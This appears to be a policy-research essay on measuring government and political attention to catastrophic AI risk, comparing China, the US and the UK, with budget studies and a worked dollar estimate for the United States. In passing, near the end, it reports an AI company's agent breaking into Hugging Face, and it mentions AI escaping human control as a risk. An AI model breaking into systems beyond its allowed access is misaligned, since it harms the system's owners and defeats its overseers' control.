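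Public concern is the hardest thing to measure. Chinese citizens can complain through an official system of letters and visits, which handles more than 10 million cases a year, but officials often try to make complaining difficult or risky. Polls are also less reliable in countries where people may fear answering honestly. Without good evidence, an estimate for China should therefore leave mass attention blank, because a zero would suggest that nobody cares.

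### Catastrophic risk in Chinese documents

Technical standards provide the clearest evidence of concern. TC260, the national committee that writes cybersecurity standards, published version 2.0 of its AI Safety Governance Framework in September 2025. *How China Views AI Risks and What to do About Them* (Sheehan and Singer, 2025) found that the framework showed growing concern about the misuse of open-source models and loss of control over AI. China Daily quotes a researcher at the Shanghai Artificial Intelligence Laboratory who said the framework aimed to protect, among other things, humanity's long-term survival. TC260 has since set up a working group on AI safety, and version 3.0 of the framework followed in September 2026. That same month, China's AI regulator warned of loss of control and of biological risks from AI, according to Concordia AI's *AI Safety in China*.

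Other official work gives these dangers less priority. A report by a major state-affiliated think tank acknowledges that advanced AI could escape control but ranks this risk as a medium-to-low priority because it seems unlikely to happen soon (Concordia AI's *AI Safety in China #24*). This is probably the report described in ChinAI's *AI Safety/Security Governance Research Report (CAICT 2025)*, whose four authors had ties to the think tank, an industry alliance and the ministries of industry and public security. If so, the ranking is better evidence of official thinking than an academic paper would be. National guidelines on AI emergencies also only briefly mention the risks of the most advanced models.

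Concordia AI looks for news about AI safety, so its newsletter probably makes the subject seem more prominent than it is in Chinese politics. According to Carnegie Endowment (2025), China has increasingly treated AI as an engine of economic growth since early 2025, while also talking more concretely about catastrophic risk. In February 2025, China launched a counterpart to other countries' AI safety institutes.

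President Xi Jinping opened the World AI Conference in Shanghai on July 17, 2026, and called for AI to remain under human control at all times. According to DW, he wanted laws, monitoring, early warnings and emergency responses to achieve this. But "human control" could mean much more than preventing an AI system from escaping. One contributor to DigiChina's *Forum* points to an essay, published the day before in the party's main theory journal, that seemed to use the idea to include preserving human judgment and power.

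According to China's State Council (2026), Xi also used the speech to urge countries not to stretch the idea of national security too far in AI, which sounds like a criticism of American export controls. Coders should divide a speech with several purposes by subject, as they would a hearing.

Translation creates a similar difficulty. The Chinese word *anquan* means both safety and security, and can cover threats to the party's rule. Human Rights in China's *Digital Rights Report* (2026) describes research that found that technical standards for generative AI contain a growing number of political requirements. A test of whether a chatbot criticises the party has a relevance share of zero, even if it appears in the standard as a safety test.

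Actions can also fall short of stated commitments. In October 2025, AI Frontiers' *Is China Serious About AI Safety?* reported that no Chinese company had fulfilled the safety commitments it signed at the 2024 Seoul summit. Compliance among companies elsewhere was also uneven.

### Long neglect and sudden change

Even a good count of Chinese signals could mislead if attention changes in bigger jumps there than in democracies. Chan and Zhao (2016), in *Punctuated Equilibrium and the Information Disadvantage of Authoritarianism*, tested this with the budgets of 28 Chinese provinces and autonomous regions from 1995 to 2012. For each spending category, they calculated the yearly change in its share of the budget:

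change = 100 × (share this year − share last year) ÷ share last year

If a category's share goes from 2% to 3%, the change is 50%. The pattern of changes was then measured with L-kurtosis, which is higher when most changes are tiny and a few are enormous. It can't exceed 1, and it is 0.123 for changes that follow a normal curve.

| Government | L-kurtosis |
| --- | --- |
| Chinese regions, average | 0.87 |
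| Hong Kong, 1946–1985 | 0.71 |
| United States, national | 0.54 |
| Hong Kong, 1985–2007 | 0.49 |
| US states | 0.40 |
| United Kingdom, national | 0.37 |

Sudden jumps in China were puzzling because its leaders face little open opposition, and the usual explanation for such jumps in democracies is that opponents can block change until pressure overwhelms them. Chan and Zhao argue that silencing opponents also removes the people who would point out new problems. Junior officials have reasons to tell their superiors that current policy works, so leaders may hear of a problem only when it threatens their rule. Nobody then restrains their response.

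To test this, they used labour disputes as a sign of unrest that officials would notice. Regions with more disputes per person tended to have smoother budgets. The rank correlation was −0.276, so the region with more disputes had the smoother budget in about 64% of pairs. This modestly supports their theory. They don't claim that poor information is the only cause, and pressure from the central government could also matter.

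A comparison within countries is stronger, because culture and institutions change less over time than they differ between countries. Baumgartner, Carammia and colleagues (2017), in *Budgetary change in authoritarian and democratic regimes*, compared budgets in periods of greater and lesser freedom:

| Country | Less free period | Freer period |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Russia | 0.515 | 0.446 |
| Turkey | 0.706 | 0.657 |
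| Brazil | 0.354 | 0.321 |
| Malta under British rule, then self-government | 0.652 | 0.569 |

Budgets jumped less in the freer period in all four countries, which would happen by chance one time in 16. Malta's figure fell further, to 0.483, in the years after 2000. But by ordinary kurtosis, which extreme values affect more, Brazil's budgets jumped more in the freer period. More freedom also lowered L-kurtosis only slightly, by less than 0.1 in each comparison, and Turkey's free period still scored far above Russia's unfree one. The gap between Chinese regions and US states is nearly 0.5, so the lack of political freedom may explain only part of it.

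*Punctuated equilibrium through autocracy and democracy*, by Sebok and Berki, used 155 years of Hungarian budgets and also found support for the idea that democracies benefit from better information. *Policy Punctuations and Issue Diversity on the Chinese Government Agenda, 1949-2022* applied the Comparative Agendas Project's codes to China's national five-year plans and laws. It found that long stable periods ended in large changes, especially when leaders changed.

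None of this research is about AI, and provincial budgeting is very different from making national decisions about advanced models. Catastrophic AI risk could be especially easy to neglect because it has caused no mass protests. But Chinese AI experts publish their concerns and write standards with regulators, so central leaders may hear about this risk more easily than about a provincial labour problem.

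If a government's attention does jump, a single year is as poor a baseline for it as a single month is for news coverage. An ordinary year would understate the long-run average, and a year with a jump would greatly overstate it.

### Differences among democracies

Democracies also differ in who introduces bills and how likely those bills are to pass. In Congress, individual members introduce thousands of bills and about 3% become law. In the United Kingdom, the government controls most of the House of Commons' timetable and usually has a majority, so most government bills pass. If nine in ten do, a government bill is 30 times as likely to become law as an average bill in Congress. A British backbencher's bill is much less likely to pass than a government bill, so backbench bills should have their own column.

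Members of the European Parliament can't formally introduce a law. They can ask the European Commission, the European Union's executive, to propose one, and then amend and vote on the result together with the Council, which represents national governments. A count of members' bills would therefore be zero however much they cared about AI. Better measures are Commission proposals, parliamentary amendments and the time committees spend on them.

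The chart has no row for the EU, although the EU belongs to the G20. It counts Italy's national AI law but leaves out the EU's AI Act, which applies in all 27 member countries. Under that act, developers of general-purpose models with systemic risk have had to assess and reduce those risks since August 2025. Adding the French, German and Italian totals would still leave out the act, and counting it once for each member country would overstate its weight.

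Baumgartner and colleagues, in their account of the Comparative Agendas Project, cite a study of three democracies in which the stage of policymaking mattered more than the country. Comparing American hearings with British laws would mix the effects of stage and country, so researchers should compare hearings with committee inquiries and laws with laws.

### The US–China AI dialogue

Talks between governments produce the most comparable records for the two sides. According to Axios's *U.S. and China agree to 'super intelligence' dialogue amid AI tensions* (2026), the United States announced a channel for AI incidents and a "Super Intelligence Dialogue" on September 25, 2026, after a summit between Trump and Xi. China's statement the next day called the dialogue the "China-U.S. AI Dialogue", according to The Express Tribune's *China, US agree on trade, AI cooperation*. A coder who relied on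 the names would give the American announcement a much higher relevance share for the same talks.

The two presidents had first agreed to a dialogue in May. Concordia AI's *China-US launch AI dialogue. Chinese experts are cautiously optimistic* said the agreement promised to end a two-year freeze in direct talks on AI safety. At the previous round, held in Geneva in 2024, both delegations spent the same hours in the room but had different aims. The United States sent technical experts to discuss extreme risks, while China sent foreign policy experts who wanted export controls lifted, according to Carnegie Endowment (2026).

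Opinions differ on how much the new talks could achieve. McGuire, in *How Trump Should Approach AI Talks With China*, argued before a Trump–Xi summit that Beijing would not negotiate in good faith on safety and recommended pressure through export controls. MacCarthy and Schonander (2026), in *How the US and China can cooperate to reduce urgent AI risks*, favour a modest exchange of technical practices that excludes export controls. Asia Society's *A Pragmatic Roadmap for the Bureaucratic Complexities* warns that without agencies that can test models and follow up, leaders' support produces only "a channel rather than a process".

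For now, the announcement should count as one speech in each country. It would deserve more weight if named agencies exchanged test results or handled an incident together.

### A procedure for comparing countries

Public records show only part of a government's attention. Let A be the attention it really gives, v the fraction that outsiders can see, and O the amount they observe:

O = v × A

If v stays the same from one year to the next, it cancels when a researcher compares the two years, so a 50% rise in O means a 50% rise in A. Between countries it doesn't cancel. If outsiders can see 60% of the attention in Washington and 10% in Beijing, equal attention will look six times greater in Washington. This is the main reason to compare changes within each country first:

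1. List the jobs that attention does, such as putting AI on leaders' agendas, drafting rules, adopting them and enforcing them.
2. For each job, find the acts that do it in each country, whatever their names.
3. Apply the same definition of catastrophic risk to the original texts, using coders who read the language.
4. Compare each country with its own past over several years, and note anything that could have changed v, such as tighter censorship or a move to private briefings.
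5. Compare levels between countries last, and only as ranges.

For example, suppose a researcher observes 120 hours of relevant attention in one country, where v, the share of attention that can be observed, is between 40% and 80%, and 20 hours in another, where v is between 5% and 25%. The true totals are between 150 and 300 hours in the first country and between 80 and 400 in the second. The observed total is six times higher in the first country, but the ranges overlap, so the researcher can't tell which country gave the subject more time.

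Trackers can help with the second step, but they have gaps. AGORA files the first version of the Chinese framework, *AI Safety Governance Framework v1.0 (TC260)*, under an authority "not tracked by name", so a search by government body could miss it.

### The United States, the United Kingdom and China in 2026

The table applies the procedure to three countries, with a rough judgement of how far each can be trusted.

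| Question | United States | United Kingdom | China |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Is it on leaders' agendas? | Yes, but the president opposes global control of AI | Yes, mainly through international meetings | Yes, in Xi's July speech |
| Who is drafting rules on it? | Members of Congress | No government bill on frontier AI | TC260, and experts with draft AI laws |
| Are there binding duties aimed at it? | In some states | No | Mostly rules on other AI subjects |
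| Change since 2025 | More attention, in both directions | More speeches, little visible drafting | More attention from top leaders and regulators |
| Confidence in the change | High | Medium | Medium for its direction, low for its size |

The change in China is fairly easy to see because the same events recur. Premier Li Qiang opened the World AI Conference in 2025, according to Concordia AI's *Special Edition*, and Xi attended for the first time a year later. His attendance shows AI had become more important to the leadership, though SCMP's *Xi Jinping calls for ‘openness’, opposes ‘one country’ rule in AI* (2026) linked it to geopolitical strategy. The new version of TC260's framework is better evidence of attention to safety. In the United States, the federal government spent much of 2025 removing AI rules, so the safety bills introduced in July 2026 were a clear change even though none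 had passed.

Levels are much less certain. China has at least three sets of binding AI rules, on generative AI, labelling and human-like services. As enacted duties, they score 150 on the steep scale used earlier for laws. If their relevance share is zero, only spillover counts. The score is then 15 if the spillover is 0.1, the value for officials having learned more about AI, and 90 if it is 0.6, the value for legal powers that regulators could use against dangerous models. California's SB 53 scores 44 if it gets the weight suggested earlier for incident reporting, so China's three sets of rules could score anywhere from about a third of that to about twice as much. Finding out whether Chinese regulators have ever delayed a model because of dangerous capabilities would narrow this range more than counting additional documents.

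## A worked estimate for the United States

For 2025, the latest year with complete counts, political attention that supported action on catastrophic AI risk in the United States comes to about $5 million. Most of the inputs behind that figure are assumptions, so how it changes with them matters more than the figure itself. One formula covers every kind of item:

equivalent resources = count × consequence weight × [r + s(1 − r)] × direction × unit price

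Here r is the relevance share and s is spillover. Direction is 1 for an item that supports safety measures, 0 for a neutral one and −1 for one that opposes them. For a mixed group, the calculation uses the share of items that are supportive. It counts opposing items separately.

### From witnesses to dollars

Stanford HAI counted 102 witnesses at AI hearings in Congress in 2025. Suppose that 10% of their testimony was about catastrophic risk, and that spillover from the rest was 0.10, the value suggested earlier for officials who have learned more about how AI works. The adjustment is then 0.10 + 0.10 × 0.90, or 0.19, so the 102 witnesses count as about 19 witness-equivalents.

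The hearings Leach studied lasted about 43 minutes per witness. At that rate, Congress spent about 73 hours on AI hearings in 2025. If the relevance share is 10%, about seven of those hours concerned catastrophe.

A hearing with four witnesses costs about $117,000 to hold, or $29,355 per witness. If half of the attention supported safety measures:

102 × 1 × 0.19 × 0.5 × $29,355 = about $284,000

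The half is a guess. Public Citizen's *Generative Influence* counts more than 3,500 lobbyists who reported working on AI at least once in 2025, about a quarter of all federal lobbyists. The count doesn't show how many of them wanted safety rules.

### Adding bills and laws

Nobody seems to have published what an American law costs to make, so the cost here is an assumed base amount multiplied by the consequence weight. An introduced bill is assumed to have a weight of 1 and to cost $20,000, or a tenth of a researcher-year. A law that creates a binding duty has a weight of 50 on the steep scale, so it counts as $1 million. That figure is not purely a production cost, because the weights also reflect what a law does.

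The relevance share for federal bills should be low. American Action Forum's *Artificial Intelligence (AI) Policy Tracker* sorts bills by purpose and, in a sample of 12 from the current Congress, files six under "mitigating harms": two on children and chatbots, two on copyright, one on telecommunications networks and one on layoffs. None of the 12 is mainly about catastrophe. The closest is the American Leadership in AI Act, which would standardise red-teaming (attacking a system on purpose to find its flaws) but also covers deepfakes, school courses and tax credits. A share of 0.05 seems generous for 2025, though it would be too low for the weeks after the Hugging Face breach.

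State bills were probably even less relevant. The Cato Institute's *States Remain AI Regulatory Leader* reports that states introduced over 250 bills on AI in healthcare in 2025, mostly on disclosure, consumer protection, and how insurers and clinicians use AI. The table uses an assumed relevance share of 0.01 for state bills and zero for state laws other than California's SB 53.

| Item, 2025 | Count | Weight (assumed) | r + s(1 − r) (assumed) | Supporting share (assumed) | Unit price (assumed) | Equivalent resources |
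| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Witnesses in Congress | 102 | 1 | 0.19 | 0.5 | $29,355 | $0.28 million |
| Federal bills | 150 (assumed) | 1 | 0.145 | 0.5 | $20,000 | $0.22 million |
| AI sections of the defence act | 37 | 1 | 0.145 | 0.5 | $20,000 | $0.05 million |
| Take It Down Act | 1 | 50 | 0.10 | 1 | $20,000 | $0.10 million |
| State bills not enacted | 1,064 | 1 | 0.109 | 0.5 | $20,000 | $1.16 million |
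| California's SB 53 | 1 | 50 | 0.88 | 1 | $20,000 | $0.88 million |
| Other state laws with binding duties | 50 (assumed) | 50 | 0.10 | 0.5 | $20,000 | $2.50 million |
| Other state laws without them | 99 (assumed) | 1 | 0.10 | 0.5 | $20,000 | $0.10 million |
| Total | | | | | | $5.29 million |

The Take It Down Act is a federal law against sharing intimate images without consent, including AI deepfakes. The number of state bills comes from MultiState.ai and the figure of 150 state laws from Stanford HAI, so the two counts may not be exactly comparable.

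The total is equivalent to about 26 researcher-years. Almost half of it comes from state laws that are unrelated to catastrophe and count only through spillover. If spillover were zero everywhere, the total would fall to about $1 million, and SB 53 would account for two thirds of that. Counting New York's RAISE Act in the same year would add about as much as SB 53 does.

The table omits private meetings, news coverage and some of the time that congressional staff spend on AI. If each of the 535 members of Congress had an aide who spent a tenth of her time on AI, that would add about $0.5 million after the same discounts as for hearings, but some of those hours would have gone into hearings and bills that the table already includes. A thousand news stories, valued at the cost of reporters' time, would add at most $1 million.

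If a quarter of the attention to mixed items went to opposing safety measures, the opposing account totals about $2.2 million. That account should also list two executive orders, without a dollar value. The January 2025 order aimed to remove barriers to AI development, and the December order created a task force to challenge state AI laws in court.

Mass attention is measured separately and is not included in the dollar total. Based on polls from autumn 2026, AI as a whole scores between 15 and 30 on the 0 to 100 index described earlier, and catastrophic risk scores lower.

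### Adding attention to money

The next step is to compare this total with a baseline of other resources. The 2025 staff count includes about 415 people in non-technical work outside government. At $200,000 each, they cost $83 million a year. This baseline is worldwide because the count doesn't give a total for the United States. A smaller US baseline would mean that including attention changes the estimate more.

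If money and attention are substitutes, counting attention raises the field's estimated resources from $83 million to $88.3 million. An extra dollar is then worth 94% of what it would be if only money counted.

Suppose a donor is comparing AI governance with another problem that is just as important and tractable and also has $83 million in funding, but only $1 million of attention. The three formulas from the start of the analysis give different advice:

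| Treatment | Value of a dollar in AI governance, compared with the other problem |
| --- | --- |
| Substitutes, logarithmic returns | 5% lower |
| Complements, constant returns overall | 2.3 times as high |
| Complements, logarithmic returns | The same |

The donor should therefore choose the other problem under the first treatment and AI governance under the second, even though the counts, weights and prices are the same in both. The penalty to AI governance under the first treatment is small because $5.3 million of attention is little compared with $83 million of funding. A donor who thinks the first two treatments are equally likely to be right should prefer AI governance, since she has much more to gain than to lose. But if the attention were worth hundreds of millions of dollars, the penalty under the first treatment would be large.

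### Which input moves the answer most

The next table changes one input at a time and leaves the others at their middle values. The last column shows the value of an extra dollar under the substitutes formula as a share of its value when only money is counted.

| Input | Low, middle, high | Total attention at low and high | Value kept at low and high |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Price of an introduced bill | $5,000, $20,000, $100,000 | $1.5 million, $25.3 million | 98%, 77% |
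| Spillover, except for SB 53 | 0.05, 0.10, 0.50 | $3.3 million, $21.6 million | 96%, 79% |
| Weight of a binding law | 6, 50, 100 | $2.2 million, $8.8 million | 97%, 90% |
| Supporting share of mixed items | 0.25, 0.50, 0.80 | $3.1 million, $7.9 million | 96%, 91% |
| Other state laws with binding duties | 20, 50, 100 | $3.8 million, $7.7 million | 96%, 91% |
| Price of a hearing | $70,000, $117,000, $500,000 | $5.2 million, $6.2 million | 94%, 93% |
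| Relevance share of hearings | 0.02, 0.10, 0.44 | $5.2 million, $5.8 million | 94%, 94% |
| Other funding | $18.4 million, $83 million, $566 million | $5.3 million in both cases | 78%, 99% |

The estimate of attention per bill affects the total most, partly because the estimate for every law depends on it. Its range is wide, and the total is also more sensitive to it than to spillover: doubling attention per bill raises the total by 95%, while doubling spillover raises it by 77%. A researcher could narrow the range fairly easily by asking legislative staff to record the hours they spend on a few dozen bills, but spillover would be much harder to measure.

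By contrast, the relevance share of hearings has little effect on the total. Coding every transcript from 2025 would take weeks and change the total by perhaps half a million dollars. That isn't worth doing to improve this estimate, though it would be for someone who wants to know what Congress discusses.

The estimate depends about as much on the amount of other funding as on the price of a bill. The low value for other funding is the figure in *A Genealogy of AI Safety* for governance work in 2023, up from $0.4 million in 2018. The high value is Manifund's total for 2025, which includes technical research.

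The high price for a hearing is what the advocate pays in the lobbying example, and we can compare it with one real budget. The Center for AI Policy, a small group that lobbied only on catastrophic AI risk, reported spending $531,720 on lobbying across eight filings from 2024 to mid-2025, according to Legis1. If the group brought about two hearings that would not otherwise have happened, each cost it about $266,000, but if it brought about none, we can't calculate a price from its spending.

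Setting all seven attention inputs to their low values gives a total of about $0.2 million, and setting them all to their high values gives $474 million. An extra dollar keeps nearly all of its value in the low case and 15% in the high case. Neither extreme is likely, because the errors would all have to be in the same direction, but publishing only the middle figure hides a very wide range.

### Checking someone else's estimate

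Six faults are common in estimates like this one, and readers can often spot them without redoing the work.

An estimate that doesn't define its unit may differ greatly from another credible estimate of the same thing. For example, states had enacted 109 or 137 AI laws in 2026 by July 1, depending on whether the 28 on data centres count, according to Tech Policy Press. Totals for AI money in the midterms have the same problem if they don't separate money raised from money spent. By the end of June, the two biggest groups had raised more than $200 million and spent at least $44 million, according to CNBC's *What AI companies want for the millions they’re spending on elections* (2026).

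A change of method usually shows up as a sudden jump or fall in the year of a new edition or source. Coefficient Giving says it committed $168 million to technical AI safety, security and fieldbuilding in 2024 and $351 million in 2025, a rise of 109%. Manifund puts the same funder's 2025 total at $409 million because it adds up two public grant lists that cover a different set of grants. Combining the funder's 2024 figure with Manifund's 2025 figure would give a rise of 143%. Readers can check for this in the footnotes, especially below a chart with one unusually steep year.

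Peak months can distort an estimate that covers a short period or multiplies a monthly figure by 12. Coefficient Giving committed $352 million in August 2026, slightly more than in all of 2025. Twelve such months would come to $4.2 billion, but the funder expected to commit a little over $1 billion that year. Bills can also cluster. On July 21, 2026, the day OpenAI admitted that its agent had broken into Hugging Face, Senator Mark Warner introduced a bill to create a testing framework for frontier models, and other bills on frontier security followed (Tech Policy Press, *July 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup*, 2026). An estimate based on that month would greatly overstate how much attention Congress normally gives the subject.

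Counting every mention of AI as attention to catastrophe overstates how crowded the field is. The quickest way to check for this mistake is to read ten of the counted items. One federal enactment in the Emerging Technology Observatory's collection allows grants for teaching high-school military cadets a dozen subjects, including AI. Steptoe's *Federal AI Legislative Tracker* (2026) includes a bill that would stop online platforms from taking money to show fraudulent advertisements. The same mistake is worse with spending. Stanford HAI puts federal spending on AI-related grants and contracts at about $5.9 billion in 2024. Adding all of that to the $83 million baseline would cut the estimated value of an extra dollar to little more than 1% of what it was, although nearly all of the spending was for using or developing AI.

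A related warning sign is a count of risks with no measure of how much emphasis each one received, as in the comparison of state reports by Migineishvili and colleagues. An estimate with no stated rule for passing mentions probably counts them in full.

When an estimate counts opposition as support, every order or law adds to the total, so a year in which a government removes safety rules looks like a year of progress. MultiState's *Artificial Intelligence (AI) Legislation* includes "right to compute" measures and regulatory sandboxes, which let companies test products under lighter rules, among its "AI-related" bills. That makes sense for clients who want to follow everything, but anyone using the list to measure support for safety first has to code whether each bill supports or opposes it. In a net total, counting an opposing law as support causes an error of twice the law's value, because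 the calculation adds that value instead of subtracting it.

A point estimate without a range often has more digits than its inputs can justify. The total above could have appeared as $5,294,360, which would look carefully measured even though it depends on a guess about how long staff take to write a bill. Listing the inputs lets readers substitute their own. If there is no list, readers can ask the author which assumption would have to change, and by how much, to change the recommendation.
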